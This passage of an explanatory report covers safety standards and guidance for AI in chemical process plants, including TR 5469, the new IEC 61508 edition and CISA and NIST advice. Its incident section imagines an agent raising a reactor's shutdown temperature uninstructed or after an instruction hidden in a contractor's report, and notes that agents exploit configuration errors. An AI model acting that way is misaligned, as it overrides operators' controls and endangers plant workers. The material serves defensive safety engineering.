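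Under the EU AI Act, the supplier of a high-risk system must manage its risks, document and test it, and design it so that people can oversee it. The plant must assign competent people to oversee it and keep its logs for at least six months. These duties don't produce a probability of failure on demand, so a model could meet all of them and still earn no credit in a layer of protection analysis. The EU's Seveso III directive still applies to sites with large amounts of dangerous substances, and requires procedures for planning modifications whether or not they involve AI.

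### The levels and classes of TR 5469

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (TR 5469, 2024) sorts AI by its role and by how well engineers can justify it. As a technical report, it describes options but sets no requirements. The table lists its usage levels, with an example of each at the reactor.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | In a safety system, with automatic decisions possible | A learned model closes the feed valve |
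| A2 | In a safety system, without automatic decisions | A model warns technicians that the feed valve is closing slowly |
| B1 | Used only to develop a safety function that can decide automatically | An assistant writes the shutdown logic |
| B2 | Used only to develop a function that can't decide automatically | An assistant writes the program behind the slow-valve warning |
| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly | A learned controller runs the cooling |
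| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it | An agent writes production reports from a one-way copy of the data |

TR 5469's example of level C is an AI technique that changes the demand rate on a safety system. Such an indirect effect can be large. The agent that lost control of the cooling once a year raised the burst frequency to ten times the target without interfering with the shutdown.

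Level C also includes AI that provides extra risk reduction the plant doesn't depend on. A learned trip is therefore at level A1 if the plant needs its risk-reduction credit to meet the target, and at level C if it runs beside a conventional trip and receives no credit. The same distinction applies to a command check.

Level D requires enough separation to rule out any effect on the safety function. The reporting agent would no longer qualify for Level D if someone gave it an account on the engineering workstation.

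The other scale has three technology classes:

- **Class I:** developers can build and review the AI using existing safety standards. An example might be a fitted formula that corrects a level reading for the liquid's temperature.
- **Class II:** existing standards are not enough, but developers can identify further methods that give the AI the properties it needs. The small, frozen network that detects tears in steel might qualify.
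- **Class III:** nobody can identify a sufficient set of methods. A language model that decides when to stop the feed would probably belong here today.

For AI that can't meet existing standards directly, TR 5469 proposes working through three stages, from collecting the data to running the model. At each stage, developers choose the properties the application needs and derive acceptance criteria from them.

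TR 5469 also warns about models that keep learning in use. Seeing common conditions repeatedly can steer a model away from rare ones, and its behaviour gradually drifts from what engineers tested. A reactor might run normal batches for ten years without a runaway, so a model that kept learning there could get worse at catching runaways, which is what it was installed to do.

A plant can move a language model from level A1 to C or D by restricting its access, though the model stays in class III. This is the same remedy as Koelemij's restriction of authority, and it works even if nobody finds a way to verify the model.

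### The third edition of IEC 61508

The next edition of IEC 61508 adopts these classes. IEC's catalogue entry for Part 1, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026), shows that voting closed on 13 November 2026 and that the edition is still in development. IEC's entries for the hardware and software parts give the same date and status. The 2010 edition remains current until the new one appears. The new edition will not automatically create new duties for plants, because IEC 61511 refers to the 2010 edition by date.

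BSI, the British standards body, published the draft scope of Part 1 for comment. The draft applied to class I software and, together with ISO/IEC TS 22440, to class II. It mentioned class III only in a note allowing safety integrity levels for the hardware that runs software of any class. BSI's draft scope of the software part mentioned classes II and III, but the sentence is too garbled to show whether that part covers them.

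The note on hardware could mislead buyers, because a supplier could run a class III model on a computer rated SIL 2 and advertise the rating. As with the flame detector, the rating would not cover what the model misses.

Some other changes affect AI less directly. The software part adds requirements on regression testing, in which developers repeat earlier tests after a change to check that what used to work still does. A retrained model needs this kind of test. IEC's 2025 voting draft of the software part also had a binding annex on how far developers may trust the tools they use to build safety software. An AI assistant that drafts shutdown logic would probably count as such a tool, but one that drafts the hazard study might not, even though an error in the study can spread to more layers.

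The detailed requirements for class II depend on TS 22440. According to *Artificial intelligence*, a project entry from the German standards body DIN, the first part of TS 22440 covers AI within safety functions, AI used to design or verify safety functions, and conventional safety functions that protect AI-controlled equipment. A reactor with an AI controller and a conventional feed shutdown falls into the last category.

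The table combines the catalogue entries with the list of work in progress that Belliardi presented in May 2026. The date for the examples in TS 22440 comes from ISO/IEC.

| Document | Latest recorded stage |
|---|---|
| IEC 61508, third edition, parts 1 to 3 | Final vote closed 13 November 2026 |
| TS 22440-1, requirements | In progress, May 2026 |
| TS 22440-2, guidance | In progress, May 2026 |
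| TS 22440-3, examples | Comments on committee draft closed April 2026 |
| IEC 63718-1, fundamentals of industrial agents | In progress, May 2026 |
| IEC 63718-2 to 63718-5 | In preparation, May 2026 |

If IEC publishes the third edition before TS 22440 is ready, manufacturers of class II products will have a standard that depends on a missing document.

IEC 63718 is a planned series on industrial agents and multi-agent systems. Its later parts will cover development, application, design patterns and performance indicators. None of the five parts mentions safety in its title, though Belliardi says the work must consider safety and security from the start. He also thinks security standards for AI-heavy manufacturing are further behind than safety standards and more urgent, because safety systems need security to protect them.

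### Advice from CISA and its partners

Nine agencies from seven countries wrote CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). Operational technology means the computers and devices that control physical equipment. In this voluntary guidance, the agencies write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" because the models can produce plausible falsehoods. The agencies place language models mainly in business networks, working on data exported from the plant, and smaller predictive models closer to the equipment.

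The authorities advise plants to limit AI's active control of equipment without a person in the loop, warning that problems can escalate before operators notice them. The controllers at Yokkaichi and Kawasaki move valves without approval for each move, which is more autonomy than this advice favors. At the reactor, an operator could reasonably approve each new temperature setpoint but not each adjustment of the cooling valve.

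The agencies also want every AI-run process to be able to return to conventional automation or manual control. Plants should set thresholds for switching back and cover the new ways the AI can fail in their safety procedures. For the reactor, the ordinary cooling loop might take over if the agent sends no valid command for a minute. Staff need to keep their manual skills and learn to check the AI against other instruments.

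To counter drift, the agencies advise plants to keep refining their models with new data. This advice is difficult to combine with process-safety practice, because TR 5469 warns that continuous improvement undermines earlier tests, and US law requires a review before each change. A plant can satisfy all three by collecting data continuously but installing new models only as separate, reviewed versions.

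### US guidance on AI incidents

In October 2026, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, which sets out ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in which AI agents go beyond their instructions. "Super intelligence" is the US government's current term for AI. The document mainly addresses organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents with little supervision, but it may also apply to companies that deploy such agents.

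The agencies define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. Their examples include moving physical actuators without authorization. An agent that raised the reactor's shutdown temperature on its own initiative would fit the definition. If it did so because of an instruction hidden in a contractor's report, the agencies would treat the action as instructed and the event as primarily a cybersecurity incident. The distinction helps investigators, but the danger to the reactor is the same, so a plant should record both kinds of incident when it counts demands on its protection layers.

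Several of the practices apply to a plant with little change. Agents should have only the access they need, and engineers should expect them to frequently find and exploit configuration errors. The agencies recommend using AI to probe for weaknesses only where an action outside the test's scope could not harm critical systems. For the reactor, this means testing on a simulator or an isolated copy of the control system. After an incident, the operator should verify the containment before the agent resumes work.

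The agencies ask for ways to block or terminate an agent quickly. Termination may end an incident on an ordinary computer network, but the reactor still needs cooling, so this advice needs adapting. The stop command has to transfer control of the cooling valve to the ordinary control loop, and close the feed if that transfer fails.

### Gaps in the rules

None of these documents gives an assessor a method for assigning a failure probability to a learned safeguard. The assessor would still have to decide how many test demands the safeguard needs and how realistic they must be. TS 22440 might eventually help with this for class II.

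Learned controllers outside the safety system have even less coverage. The technology classes in the new IEC 61508 apply to software in safety-related systems, and the cooling agent is not part of one. IEC 61511 limits how low a failure rate an analyst may assume for the agent, but gives no method for finding the actual rate.

Another gap concerns independence between models. IEC 61511 requires an assessment of common-cause failures, which in principle covers two monitors trained on similar data. But there is no established scale for estimating β, the fraction of failures that share a common cause, from shared training data.

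Belliardi also lists standard tests, evaluations, terminology, logging and the role of people as areas without adequate standards. Responsibility is also unsettled when a supplier hosts the model and knows when it changes, but the plant knows how a change could affect the process. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin on a meeting of more than 400 participants, lists the division of responsibilities among developers, deployers and users as future work. Until authorities settle this, a plant's contract has to state who reports, tests and can refuse a model change.
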